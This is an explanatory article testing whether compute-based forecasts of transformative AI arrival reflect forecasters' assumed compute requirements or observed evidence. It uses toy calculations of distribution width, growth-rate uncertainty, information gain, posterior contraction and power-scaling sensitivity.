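# Testing whether compute-based AI timeline forecasts are driven by priors or by evidence

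## How a compute-based forecast arrives at a date

Transformative AI is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. To predict when it will arrive, a compute-based forecaster guesses how much computation it would take to train such a system, then projects how much computation developers will be able to buy each year. The forecast date is the first year in which they could buy enough.

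Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy set the pattern for these forecasts, using guesses based on biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's own contribution to AI research, and the research institute Epoch AI built a version based on the behaviour of language models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that such models increasingly shape expectations about AI and investment in it, and that nobody has systematically and independently replicated Cotra's or Davidson's.

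Suppose a compute-based model forecasts transformative AI in 2030. That date rests partly on observed trends, such as how fast companies have enlarged their training runs, and partly on an assumption about how much computation would be enough. Nobody has observed that amount, because nobody has trained a transformative system. Critics argue that the date mostly reflects this assumption. Whether they are right depends on how the inputs combine, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

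### The units

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Amounts this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. A run of 10^27 FLOP is two OOM larger than a run of 10^25.

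Raw FLOP counts don't reflect improvements in training methods. If a better algorithm reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, a run of 10^26 FLOP is equivalent to 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the older algorithm. Effective compute accounts for this difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Forecasters measure the gain from a fixed base year, so "10^32 FLOP in 2023 algorithms" is the amount a developer would need with 2023 methods. The growth rate is the number of orders of magnitude (OOM) by which effective compute increases each year.

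### A forecast without uncertainty

Take a requirement of 10^32 FLOP in 2023 algorithms, 10^25 FLOP available in 2023, and growth of one OOM a year. The gap is seven OOM, and developers close it in seven years:

arrival year = 2023 + (32 − 25) / 1 = 2030

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this step "simple division", and it is central to every compute-based forecast.

All three figures come from published work. The requirement comes from Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (May 2023), in which Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, centred his own estimate somewhere around 10^32 FLOP. The starting point comes from Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which puts the largest training run of that time on the order of 10^25 FLOP. The growth rate is rounded from a figure of 10.7 times a year in Astral Codex Ten, which combines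 a 3.6-fold yearly increase in compute with a 3.0-fold yearly gain in efficiency. John Crox, who wrote a 2025 review of Davidson's model, calculated that figure from Epoch AI's separate estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a similar rate of over ten times a year from the main training phase alone.

Barnett's own median forecast was 2045, not 2030, after he allowed for regulation, other delays and the chance that his model was wrong. The most likely single year on his curve, however, was 2029. The toy model leaves out these adjustments to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

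At this growth rate, an error of one OOM in the requirement moves the date by one year, so a thousandfold error moves it by only three. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed to close the whole gap. In *Takeoff speeds update*, Crox infers growth of about 2.5 times a year, or 0.4 OOM, from Davidson's original settings. At that rate, the same seven OOM take between 17 and 18 years, and the toy date moves from 2030 to 2040.

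### From one date to a probability

Nobody knows the requirement to within a factor of ten, so forecasters replace the single number with a requirement distribution: a probability distribution over the effective compute needed to train transformative AI. Its width is its standard deviation in OOM. Barnett gave his a width of about three. The division then becomes a comparison, which is the core formula of the method:

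P(arrival by year t) = the share of the requirement distribution that lies below the effective compute available in year t

If the distribution is a bell curve on the OOM scale, with centre μ and width σ, and developers start from c OOM in 2023 and add g each year, the formula reads

P(arrival by t) = Φ((c + g(t − 2023) − μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the function that gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. Put in the toy's numbers and Barnett's width. In 2027 developers have 10^29 FLOP, one standard deviation short of the centre, and the probability is 16%. It reaches 50% in 2030 and 84% in 2033. The date in the toy has turned into the median of a curve.

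Growth is uncertain too, so published models simulate it. Each simulation in Epoch AI's model draws a requirement and a set of growth rates. For each year, it multiplies the money spent on the largest training run by the FLOP a dollar buys and by the accumulated gain from better algorithms. Transformative AI arrives when the product exceeds the requirement, and the probability for a given year is the percentage of simulations in which it has arrived by then. This is the same formula, averaged over possible growth paths. Growth also slows along these paths, because spending cannot outgrow the world economy forever and the model caps algorithmic gains. The requirement therefore stays out of reach in some simulations, which is why the model's probability reaches only 91% by 2100.

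### Which inputs anyone has measured

The inputs differ a good deal in how far observation supports them.

| Input | Observed | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Past growth | When growth slows, and at what ceiling |
| Chip performance per dollar | Past growth | Whether it continues |
| Algorithmic progress | Past gains on particular tasks | The reference point, and whether the gains carry over to transformative tasks |
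| Scaling laws | How a model's error falls as compute and data grow | How low the error has to be |
| Requirement | Nothing directly | The centre and the width |

Spending and chip performance are the inputs with the strongest evidence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that the cost of training frontier models grows 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the five times a year that Epoch AI finds when it estimates the training compute of language models directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses five times a year. The toy model's supply forecast for 2025, 10^27 FLOP in 2023 algorithms, can be checked against Grok 4, a model xAI released that year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. With algorithms improving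 three times a year for two years, that is equivalent to roughly 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023 algorithms, so the forecast was too low by less than one order of magnitude.

Forecasters can measure past growth in compute, but they have to assume that it will continue. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Those runs could stop adding to growth after 2027, which would slow it unless developers compensate with more chips. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* caps spending at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, a hundredfold range that its builders call tentative. Participants in the XPT, a forecasting tournament that closed in October 2022, gave their own figures for several of the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* finds their figures for spending and algorithmic progress radically different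 from Epoch AI's trend lines. Some of that gap exists because Epoch AI could use newer research that the tournament's forecasters did not yet have.

Algorithmic progress is only loosely a measured input. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the gain at two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds about nine among frontier models, with estimates from three to forty. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives ten, with an 80% interval from two to fifty, and its writer adds that the guess might change from day to day. With compute growing five times a year and the requirement still at 10^32, the toy model gives 2030 for a software gain of two, 2027 for ten, and the end of 2025 for fifty. That last date has passed without any change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Disagreement over a supposedly measured input can therefore move the date by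 more than four years even if the guess about the requirement stays the same.

Better data would not fully solve the problem, because some innovations help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Scale-dependent changes of this kind account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the paper extrapolates for 2012 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference model, and can range from zero to unbounded. This makes a unit like "FLOP in 2023 algorithms" hard to interpret at 10^32 FLOP, because nobody has run 2023 algorithms at that size or knows how they would compare with newer ones.

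Forecasters have also had to apply measurements from one field to another. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from a historical rate of progress in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and multiplies it by a factor for how much faster or slower progress towards transformative models might be. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get values for that factor.

Scaling laws are equations that relate a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers fit them to the training results of many models, and they have held across several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI uses a scaling law to derive its compute requirement, but the law does not determine how small the error must be before a system can transform an economy. The forecaster has to supply that threshold, just as Cotra has to supply the comparison with the brain in her approach.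 Sarma and colleagues credit compute-based models with being grounded in transistors, FLOP and dollars, but say the brain comparison's link to general AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated".

### What "prior" means here

People often use Bayesian terms to argue that a forecast restates its assumptions. A prior is a probability distribution before taking some stated body of data into account, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. The likelihood, which connects them, is how probable the observed data would be under each possible value of the unknown. Suppose a training run of 10^25 FLOP did not produce transformative AI. That would be very surprising if the true requirement were 10^24 FLOP, but expected if it were 10^30. To get the posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior at each value by the likelihood at that value, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up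 to one.

The requirement distribution usually incorporates evidence already, so it is misleading to call it the prior and the growth trends the evidence. Barnett reached his distribution after working with a scaling law fitted to real language models, and he wrote two months after GPT-4 came out, when it was clear that GPT-4 had not transformed the economy. Whether a distribution is a prior depends on which data are still to come, so Barnett's is a posterior relative to what people knew in 2020 but a prior relative to the models of 2025 and 2026.

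Forecasters also don't usually use Bayes' rule to get from one distribution to the next. Crox lowered the compute requirement in Davidson's model from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, placed those systems at roughly 10^27 effective FLOP, and kept Davidson's assumption that six orders of magnitude separate 1% automation from full automation. That change alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to 2032. The change responds to evidence about what 2024 systems can do, but it also relies on the 2.5% estimate, which Crox himself calls hard to ground empirically. The calculation contains no likelihood, so the eight-year shift can't be cleanly attributed to either data or opinion.

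Epoch AI's interactive model is an exception because it applies an explicit Bayesian update for past training runs that did not produce transformative AI, though the distribution it updates already combines a fitted scaling law with staff polls. Applying the same update to Barnett's figures risks double counting. Barnett already knew that a 10^25 FLOP run had not transformed the economy when he chose 10^32, so updating on that result again would count it twice. The same result at 5 × 10^26 FLOP came later and is new evidence.

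## What changing the width of the requirement distribution does to the forecast

Barnett had to choose two numbers that nobody has measured, a centre of 10^32 FLOP and a width of three OOM. Moving the centre by one OOM moves the toy forecast by one year. The effect of the width is harder to work out. The width expresses how unsure the forecaster is, so changing it should change the forecast if forecasts mostly restate guesses. The test is to hold the centre fixed, vary the width, and compare the resulting forecasts.

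The toy forecast is simple enough for an exact version of this test. Developers start from 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and gain one OOM a year. The requirement follows a bell curve on the OOM scale, so it is lognormal in FLOP. The widths to compare are 1.5, 3 and 6 OOM. At a width of 1.5 OOM, about two-thirds of the probability lies between 10^30.5 and 10^33.5 FLOP, a thousandfold range. At 6 OOM, that share lies between 10^26 and 10^38 FLOP, a trillionfold range.

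### Removing what compute has already passed

A wide curve puts some probability on amounts of compute that developers have already used. If training runs have reached 10^25 FLOP without transforming the world, the requirement must be higher than that, so the forecaster deletes the probability below 10^25 and scales up the rest until it adds to one. This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood of zero for requirements below the largest run so far and one for requirements above it. Cotra made a small adjustment of this kind. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, one of her biological comparisons gave substantial probability to amounts of compute that training runs had already used.

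The clean cut is a simplification, because the toy model leaves out deployment lags. A developer might train a capable enough system and then need years to deploy it, and during those years the economy would look as if the training run had fallen short.

Write d for the distance in OOM from today's compute to the centre of the curve, σ for the width and g for the growth rate. Then

P(arrival within T years) = [Φ((gT − d)/σ) − Φ(−d/σ)] / [1 − Φ(−d/σ)]

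The numerator is the probability that the requirement lies in the range compute will cross in the next T years, and the denominator is the probability that it lies above the level compute has already reached.

With a width of 3 and a starting point of 10^25 FLOP, developers reach 10^28 after three years. That is four OOM short of the centre, and 9.1% of the original curve lies below it. About 1.0% lies below 10^25 and must be excluded. Dividing the remaining 8.1 points by the 99% that is left gives an 8.2% chance that developers reach the requirement within three years.

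The median wait is the time compute needs to cross half of what remains:

median wait = [d + σ × Φ⁻¹((1 + Φ(−d/σ))/2)] / g

where Φ⁻¹ looks up the point on a bell curve that has a given share below it.

### Three widths from three standpoints

The same requirement distribution gives different forecasts depending on how much compute has already been reached, so the table runs the test at three levels. The first, 10^25, is seven orders of magnitude below the centre of the distribution. The trend reaches the second, 10^28.5, around the end of 2026 if 10^25 is the figure for mid-2023. The third, 10^32, is the centre itself, and the test assumes that compute has reached it without the forecast AI being developed.

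| Compute so far | Width (OOM) | Share already passed | Median wait | Chance within 3 years | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.5 | almost 0 | 7.0 years | 0.4% | 8.9 years |
| 10^25 | 3 | 1% | 7.0 years | 8% | 10.9 years |
| 10^25 | 6 | 12% | 7.9 years | 15% | 15.1 years |
| 10^28.5 | 1.5 | 1% | 3.5 years | 36% | 5.4 years |
| 10^28.5 | 3 | 12% | 4.0 years | 36% | 7.6 years |
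| 10^28.5 | 6 | 28% | 5.6 years | 26% | 12.3 years |
| 10^32 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.0 year | 95% | 2.5 years |
| 10^32 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 years | 68% | 4.9 years |
| 10^32 | 6 | 50% | 4.0 years | 38% | 9.9 years |

The middle standpoint is close to the real situation. Grok 4's training run is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Repeating it with the algorithms of late 2026 would be equivalent to using about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, if software has kept improving threefold each year.

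Starting from 10^25, the width has little effect on the median. Doubling it from 1.5 to 3 leaves the median unchanged to one decimal place, and doubling it again adds less than a year. Half of a bell curve lies below its centre however wide it is, so as long as compute is far below the centre, the median wait is about the distance to the centre divided by the growth rate. Over the same range of widths, the chance of arrival within three years rises from 0.4% to 15%. That chance depends on the lower tail of the curve, which the width almost completely determines.

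From 10^32 the median depends on nothing but the width and the growth rate. Half of the curve has gone. The median of the remaining half is the point three-quarters of the way up the original curve, 0.67 widths above the centre, so

median wait = 0.67 × σ / g

which gives one, two and four years. By this stage the charge against compute-based forecasts is literally true of the median. The forecaster's answer to "how much longer?" is their original uncertainty, multiplied by a constant.

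Widening the curve can also move the forecast in either direction. It raises the three-year chance when compute starts at 10^25 and lowers it when compute starts at 10^32, because a wider curve spreads probability both into the near future and far beyond it. In between, the effects roughly cancel. When compute starts at 10^28.5, the three-year chance is 36% at widths of both 1.5 and 3. A modeller who compared only those two figures would miss that the one-year chance rises from 4% to 9% and the time needed for a 90% chance rises from 5.4 years to 7.6.

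The table also shows why a forecast can slip without the forecaster changing their mind. If compute grows and transformative AI doesn't arrive, part of the requirement distribution is ruled out and the median should move later, by more when the distribution is wider. With a width of 6, the toy model run from 10^25 puts the median 7.9 years after the start. When compute reaches 10^28.5, 3.5 years have passed and the median is another 5.6 years away, or 9.1 years after the start. At 10^32 it is 11 years after the start. With a width of 1.5, the median slips by only one year between 10^25 and 10^32.

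Starting from 10^25, the median date of 2030 barely moves when the width changes fourfold. This shows only that the width isn't responsible for the date. It should not reassure anyone much, because the median moves exactly with the centre of the distribution, and the centre is also a guess.

### When the growth rate is uncertain too

So far we have assumed a growth rate of exactly one OOM a year, but forecasters don't think the rate is that certain. Once it varies, we need to ask how much of the spread in arrival dates comes from the requirement, instead of whether the requirement matters.

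The wait is the distance D that compute still has to cover, divided by the growth rate g. A small error ΔD in the distance changes the wait by ΔD/g. A small error Δg in the growth rate changes it by about −D × Δg/g², because a slightly slower rate applies to the whole distance. If the two errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add:

variance of the arrival date ≈ (σ/g)² + (d × s/g²)²

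Here s is the standard deviation of the growth rate. This is a first-order approximation, which works best when the spreads are modest.

In the toy model with a width of 3, a distance of 7, and a growth rate of 1 with a spread of 0.3, the requirement contributes 3² = 9 to the variance of the date and growth contributes (7 × 0.3)² = 4.41. The requirement therefore supplies about two-thirds of the total variance of 13.41. Uncertainty about growth raises the standard deviation of the date from 3 years to about 3.7.

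One can tell more quickly which uncertainty contributes more to the forecast's variance by comparing the width of the requirement distribution, in OOM, with the distance multiplied by the percentage uncertainty in growth. In the toy example, the width is 3 and the product is 7 × 30% = 2.1, so the requirement contributes more. If the width were below 2.1, the growth rate would contribute more. At a width of 1.5, the requirement's share of the variance drops to about a third.

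The requirement accounts for more of the forecast's variance as compute grows. After deleting the part of the requirement distribution that compute has already passed, and using the mean and variance of the rest, the requirement's share is 65% when the forecast starts from 10^25, 79% from 10^28.5 and 86% from 10^32. The share rises because an error in the growth rate matters less when the remaining gap is smaller. The result of the test therefore depends partly on when the forecast is made.

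Dividing by an uncertain growth rate also makes the approximation slightly rough. If growth is lognormal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, then in an exact calculation (leaving out the 1% cut) the requirement accounts for 63% of the variance and growth for 31%. The remaining 6% comes from their interaction, since a high requirement adds more delay when growth is slow. A normal distribution for growth would be a poor choice because it puts some probability near zero growth, where the wait becomes infinite, so the variance is undefined.

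### How uncertain is growth?

The toy model's spread of 0.3 needs some justification. The half of the growth rate that comes from bigger training runs looks well measured. Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth per year, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. That is 0.60 to 0.78 OOM, which implies a standard deviation of only about 0.05.

Most of the uncertainty in the growth rate comes from software progress. The pre-training estimates in Epoch AI's literature survey have error bars running from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and their central values range from 3 to 20 times, or 0.5 to 1.3 OOM. Epoch AI's own guess is tenfold a year, give or take a factor of five, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 OOM. Adding compute growth brings the total to 1.7 OOM a year, still with a spread of 0.55. This is faster than in the toy model, but the relative uncertainty is similar, at 32% versus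 30%. With a requirement width of 3 OOM and a distance of 7 OOM, the requirement therefore again accounts for about 64% of the variance in the forecast.

Part of this spread comes from uncertainty in the slope that links capability to training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then uses the slope to estimate how much improvement compute explains, and counts the rest as software progress. The slope comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. Averaging across the generations gives a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. LLaMA 2 alone gives a fourfold fall and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall, and the 95% intervals together run from 1 to 50. Because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest difference between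 slopes of 0.20 and 0.12 becomes a fivefold difference in the estimated rate. The researchers distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

This spread is about past growth, and uncertainty about future growth adds to it. Epoch AI's trends dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows the total computing power of newly sold AI chips growing 2.5 times a year and frontier training runs growing five times a year. If training runs eventually had to slow to the pace of chip sales, their growth rate would be 0.3 OOM a year lower, which is one standard deviation in the toy model.

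Compute growth and software growth also move together, so their errors do not cancel as independent errors would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a software gain of 2.1 times a year, alongside compute growth of 4.1 times a year, and attributes most of that gain to the increase in scale. If the relation held in future, each 0.1 OOM of lost compute growth would reduce software growth by about another 0.05 OOM. For example, training runs are expected to stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that they have been lengthening by 1.4 times a year, and that extending them beyond about nine months would not be worthwhile. Once they stopped, annual growth would fall by about 0.15 OOM directly and roughly 0.2 OOM in total. The paper's experiments used models far smaller than today's, so the size of the link is uncertain, but a forecast that draws compute growth and software growth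 independently probably understates the spread of their sum.

### Why a single growth number makes the requirement look all-important

Setting s to zero removes the growth term from the variance formula, so the requirement supplies 100% of the spread in arrival dates whatever its width. This is not a finding, because it follows from using a single number for growth where a distribution belonged.

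*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* raises this objection to her 2020 model. Cotra spent most of her effort on the requirement, which spans more than twenty OOM, and entered hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending as point estimates. Her final distribution over dates therefore left out the uncertainty in those inputs, although she did run a sensitivity analysis and described the forecasts as tentative. The comment gives the price of computation as an example. Cotra assumed it would halve every 2.5 years for fifty years, while the comment argued for something nearer the recent pace of 3.5 years. Over fifty years, a 2.5-year halving time gives 20 halvings, or 6.0 OOM, and a 3.5-year halving time gives about 14, or 4.3 OOM. Small disagreements about growth have larger effects over longer distances, as the formula's factor of d implies.

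The same comment expected that honest growth uncertainty would make the forecast much wider. It also wanted a later forecast, but mainly because it thought Cotra's hardware trend too fast. One reader replied that more uncertainty should thicken the early tail as well as the late one, and so raise the chance of arrival by 2030. The toy can settle how much each tail gains. With a width of 3, starting from 10^25 and using the lognormal growth curve with a spread of 0.3:

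| Output | Growth fixed at 1 OOM | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 3 years | 8% | 9% |
| Median wait | 7.0 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% chance within | 10.9 years | 13.0 years |

The forecast widens, and its late tail thickens far more than its early one. Halving the growth rate adds seven years to a seven-year wait, while doubling it cuts only three and a half. The median again reflects almost none of this.

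The reader also suspected that AI-specific chips would improve faster than computing in general, and they have. According to Epoch AI, AI chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, faster than either Cotra or her critic assumed. Three years of data can't settle a fifty-year forecast, but they are a good reason to enter hardware progress as a range that allows for both faster and slower improvement.

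Lowering the requirement's share of the variance does not make a forecast more empirical. Adding a broad distribution for software progress lowers the share, but much of the added distribution is also one researcher's judgement. A modeller could shrink the requirement's share to almost nothing by making the growth distribution wide enough. The variance split identifies which uncertain input matters most, but information gain is the better tool for testing whether that input came from data or opinion.

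### Running the test cleanly

A test of width should hold the centre of the distribution fixed, but a lognormal distribution has more than one centre. The median requirement in the toy model is 10^32 FLOP at every width. The average requirement in FLOP is dominated by a few enormous values, so it rises from about 10^34.6 at a width of 1.5 to 10^42.4 at a width of 3. If a modeller widened the curve from 1.5 to 3 while holding that average fixed, the median would fall by almost eight OOM, to 10^24.2, which would imply that transformative AI should probably have arrived before GPT-4. The modeller would then attribute to width an effect caused by moving the median. The modeller can avoid this by widening both sides equally on the OOM scale, and only then removing the requirements that compute has already passed. Widening only the upper side, to allow for unforeseen obstacles, also moves the centre,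 so it should be tested separately.

A median alone can hide how wide a forecast is, so a width test should also report the tails. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. He published a distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. Most people who hear "four years" would imagine something between three and five. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. A sensible minimum for a width test is to report a near-term chance, the median and a late percentile, all from the same standpoint, along with the amount of compute so far.

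The number of widths the modeller tries also matters. In *A computationally-tractable measure of global sensitivity for sampling-based Bayesian inference*, Odnoblyudova, Dellaporta and Briol (2026) distinguish local sensitivity, the effect of a tiny change around the chosen setting, from global sensitivity, the largest change in the output across a range of plausible settings. They note that practitioners usually measure neither and instead try a few variants, which can miss reasonable choices that would give quite different answers.

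In the toy model, starting from 10^28.5, widths of 1.5 and 3 both give a 36% chance of arrival within three years, so a two-variant check finds a difference of less than one percentage point. Across all widths from 1.5 to 6, however, the chance rises to 38% at a width of about 2 and then falls to 26% at 6, so the global sensitivity is 12 percentage points. Global methods take a lot of computation for large statistical models, and Odnoblyudova and colleagues designed theirs to avoid refitting the model for every variant. For a compute-based forecast with one uncertain requirement, a spreadsheet is enough to run the sweep.

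The modeller still has to justify the range of widths tested, because a forecast tested only from 2.5 to 3.5 will look robust whatever its faults. A range from 1.5 to 6 does not seem too wide, given that Barnett uses a width of 3 and Cotra's distribution spans twenty-odd OOM.

The bell curve is a convenient choice, but distributions with the same centre and width can have different tails. The next table keeps the centre at 10^32, the width at 3 OOMs and growth at one OOM a year, and replaces the bell curve with two alternatives. A flat curve gives equal probability to every OOM between 10^26.8 and 10^37.2 and none outside. A heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same width) puts more probability than the bell curve both near the centre and in the extremes. Each cell gives the median wait and the chance of arrival within three years.

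| Shape | From 10^25 | From 10^28.5 | From 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 7.0 years, 8% | 4.0 years, 36% | 2.0 years, 68% |
| Flat | 7.0 years, 12% | 4.3 years, 34% | 2.6 years, 58% |
| Heavy-tailed | 7.0 years, 4% | 3.7 years, 35% | 1.3 years, 82% |

From 10^25, the median is identical for all three shapes, while the three-year chance varies threefold. From 10^28.5, the three-year chance hardly depends on the shape, but only because the window happens to cover a part of the curve where the three shapes hold similar amounts of probability. From 10^32, the three-year chance ranges from 58% to 82%, and beyond the centre of the distribution the shapes give very different forecasts. If compute reached 10^38 with no transformative AI, the flat curve would have given that outcome zero probability, while the bell curve would still forecast a median wait of 0.8 years and the heavy-tailed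 curve 1.8. By then the forecast would depend almost entirely on how the modeller had drawn the far edge of the distribution, about which there had never been any data.

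## How to measure what the data added to a prior

Varying the width shows how much a forecast changes with the forecaster's guess, but not how much the data changed it. The claim that compute-based dates restate their assumptions is about both. Statisticians have several ways to measure the data's effect by comparing the prior with the posterior. The toy forecast is simple enough to try them all on, because its only data is that training runs have reached some amount of compute without producing transformative AI.

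### Counting the bits

Information gain is the distance from prior to posterior, measured in bits. To calculate it, take each possible value of the unknown, divide its posterior probability by its prior probability, and take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Then average the logarithms, weighting each by its posterior probability:

information gain = Σ posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

The result is zero if the data did not change the probabilities. It is one bit if the data ruled out half of the prior probability without changing the relative probabilities of the remaining possibilities, as when someone learns that a hidden card is red.

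Non-arrival works in just this way. If F is the share of the requirement distribution that compute has already passed, the ratio is 1/(1 − F) for every surviving value, so the average is easy:

information gain from non-arrival = −log₂(1 − F)

The information gained, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the prior mass above the compute reached. In the toy forecast with a width of 3, that mass is 99% at 10^25 FLOP, 88% at 10^28.5 and 50% at 10^32, so the gains are 0.01, 0.19 and 1 bit. Growing training runs from 10^25 to 10^28.5 FLOP, a factor of more than 3,000, therefore adds less than 0.2 bits.

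The gain is small because the forecaster expected the result. The formula depends only on 1 − F, the probability the forecaster had given to non-arrival. If a run of 10^28.5 FLOP had produced transformative AI, the gain would have been much larger, 3.0 bits, because the forecaster would have kept only the 12% of the distribution below that point.

Information gain is the same whether the forecaster counts in FLOP or in OOM. Successive gains from non-arrival add up, so the step from 10^25 to 10^28.5 contributes 0.19 − 0.01 = 0.18 bits. But the gain doesn't measure which way the forecast moved, or by how many years.

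### Running the model without its data

A direct way to measure what the data added to a prior is to run the model twice, once with the data and once without. *Fast approximate Bayesian inference of HIV indicators using PCA adaptive Gauss-Hermite quadrature* (2025), a study of HIV statistics, removed the likelihood from its model and simulated from the remaining prior. The simulations showed how uncertain each parameter was before any data came in. The data had barely reduced the uncertainty in seven of the model's higher-level parameters.

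Removing the data from the toy forecast means skipping the step that deletes requirements compute has already passed. The median arrival is then seven years after the start, whatever the width. Restoring the step delays the median. With a width of 3, the delay is about two weeks if AI has not arrived by 10^25 FLOP, about half a year if it has not arrived by 10^28.5, and two years if it has not arrived by 10^32.

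A run without data also shows whether the prior was sensible. Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019), in *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, recommend simulating data from the prior and checking it against what experts consider plausible. For example, a prior for a reading experiment should be reconsidered if it often generates reading times under 50 milliseconds. The equivalent check here is the share of simulations in which transformative AI has already arrived. At 10^28.5 FLOP, that share is 1% with a width of 1.5 and 28% with a width of 6. Neither figure is absurd, but a forecaster who finds 28% too high has a reason to narrow the curve or shift it toward higher compute before updating.

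### Variance contraction, and where it fails

Schad and colleagues also use a measure called posterior contraction:

contraction = 1 − (posterior variance / prior variance)

A contraction near 1 means the data removed most of the uncertainty, and a value near 0 means they removed hardly any. The next table gives the toy forecast's contraction, information gain and delay in the median date.

| Compute so far | Width (OOM) | Information gain | Variance contraction | Median date delayed by |
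|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10^25 | 3 | 0.01 bits | 6% | 0.04 years |
| 10^25 | 6 | 0.19 bits | 32% | 0.9 years |
| 10^28.5 | 1.5 | 0.01 bits | 6% | 0.02 years |
| 10^28.5 | 3 | 0.19 bits | 32% | 0.5 years |
| 10^28.5 | 6 | 0.47 bits | 49% | 2.2 years |
| 10^32 | 1.5 | 1 bit | 64% | 1.0 year |
| 10^32 | 3 | 1 bit | 64% | 2.0 years |
| 10^32 | 6 | 1 bit | 64% | 4.0 years |

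In the last three rows, where compute reaches the centre of the distribution, the variance contracts by 64% (exactly 2/π) at every width. The remaining wait is still proportional to the width the forecaster chose, as the width test showed, so this contraction does not mean that the data now dominate. Contraction compares the remaining uncertainty with the starting uncertainty, so the width, which is the thing under test, cancels out. Information gain has the same problem, since it is one bit in all three rows.

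Contraction also depends on the shape of the prior. At 10^32 FLOP, the flat distribution from the previous section contracts by 75% and the heavy-tailed one by 41%, although both gain one bit. If compute reached 10^38 without transformative AI, a forecaster with the heavy-tailed prior would have gained 5.6 bits, but the variance would be 3.7 times larger than at the start. This is because non-arrival would have ruled out all the lower values and left only the long tail. A modeller should therefore always report the forecast alongside contraction.

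### Raising the prior or the likelihood to a power

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, change the prior and the likelihood separately and see how the posterior changes. They raise the prior density to a power, rescale it so that the probabilities add up to one, and recompute the posterior. A power above 1 strengthens the prior and a power below 1 weakens it. Then they do the same to the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or less data. They estimate each new posterior by reweighting samples from the original one, which avoids refitting the model.

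The comparison sorts models into three cases. If the posterior moves with the likelihood but not with the prior, the data dominate. If it moves with both, the prior and the data may be in conflict. If it moves with the prior but hardly with the likelihood, the data are too weak to settle the question. Kallioinen and colleagues treat a sensitivity score of 0.05 as worth attention, which for a standard normal distribution corresponds to the mean moving by about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles.

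One example is a model that predicts body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same seemingly harmless prior on every coefficient. The wrist coefficient had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrists vary much less than abdomens, so the same prior was loose for the abdomen coefficient and tight for the wrist coefficient. Rescaling the priors moved the wrist coefficient from −1.45 to −1.86 and removed its sensitivity to the prior.

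Another of their examples resembles non-arrival. A researcher believes that an event occurs about once in 1,000 cases, then checks 100 cases and finds none. That result would come up about 90% of the time if the belief were right, so the researcher learns very little from it, and the posterior stays sensitive to the prior. Similarly, the forecaster in the toy forecast had given non-arrival at 10^28.5 FLOP a probability of 88%.

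Power-scaling a bell-curve prior by α divides its width by the square root of α. If the original width is 3, halving α from 1 gives a weaker prior with a width of 4.2, and doubling α from 1 gives a stronger prior with a width of 2.1. Starting from 10^28.5 FLOP, the median wait is 4.6 years with the weaker prior, 4.0 with the original and 3.6 with the stronger one. Starting from 10^32 FLOP, the waits are 2.9, 2.0 and 1.4 years.

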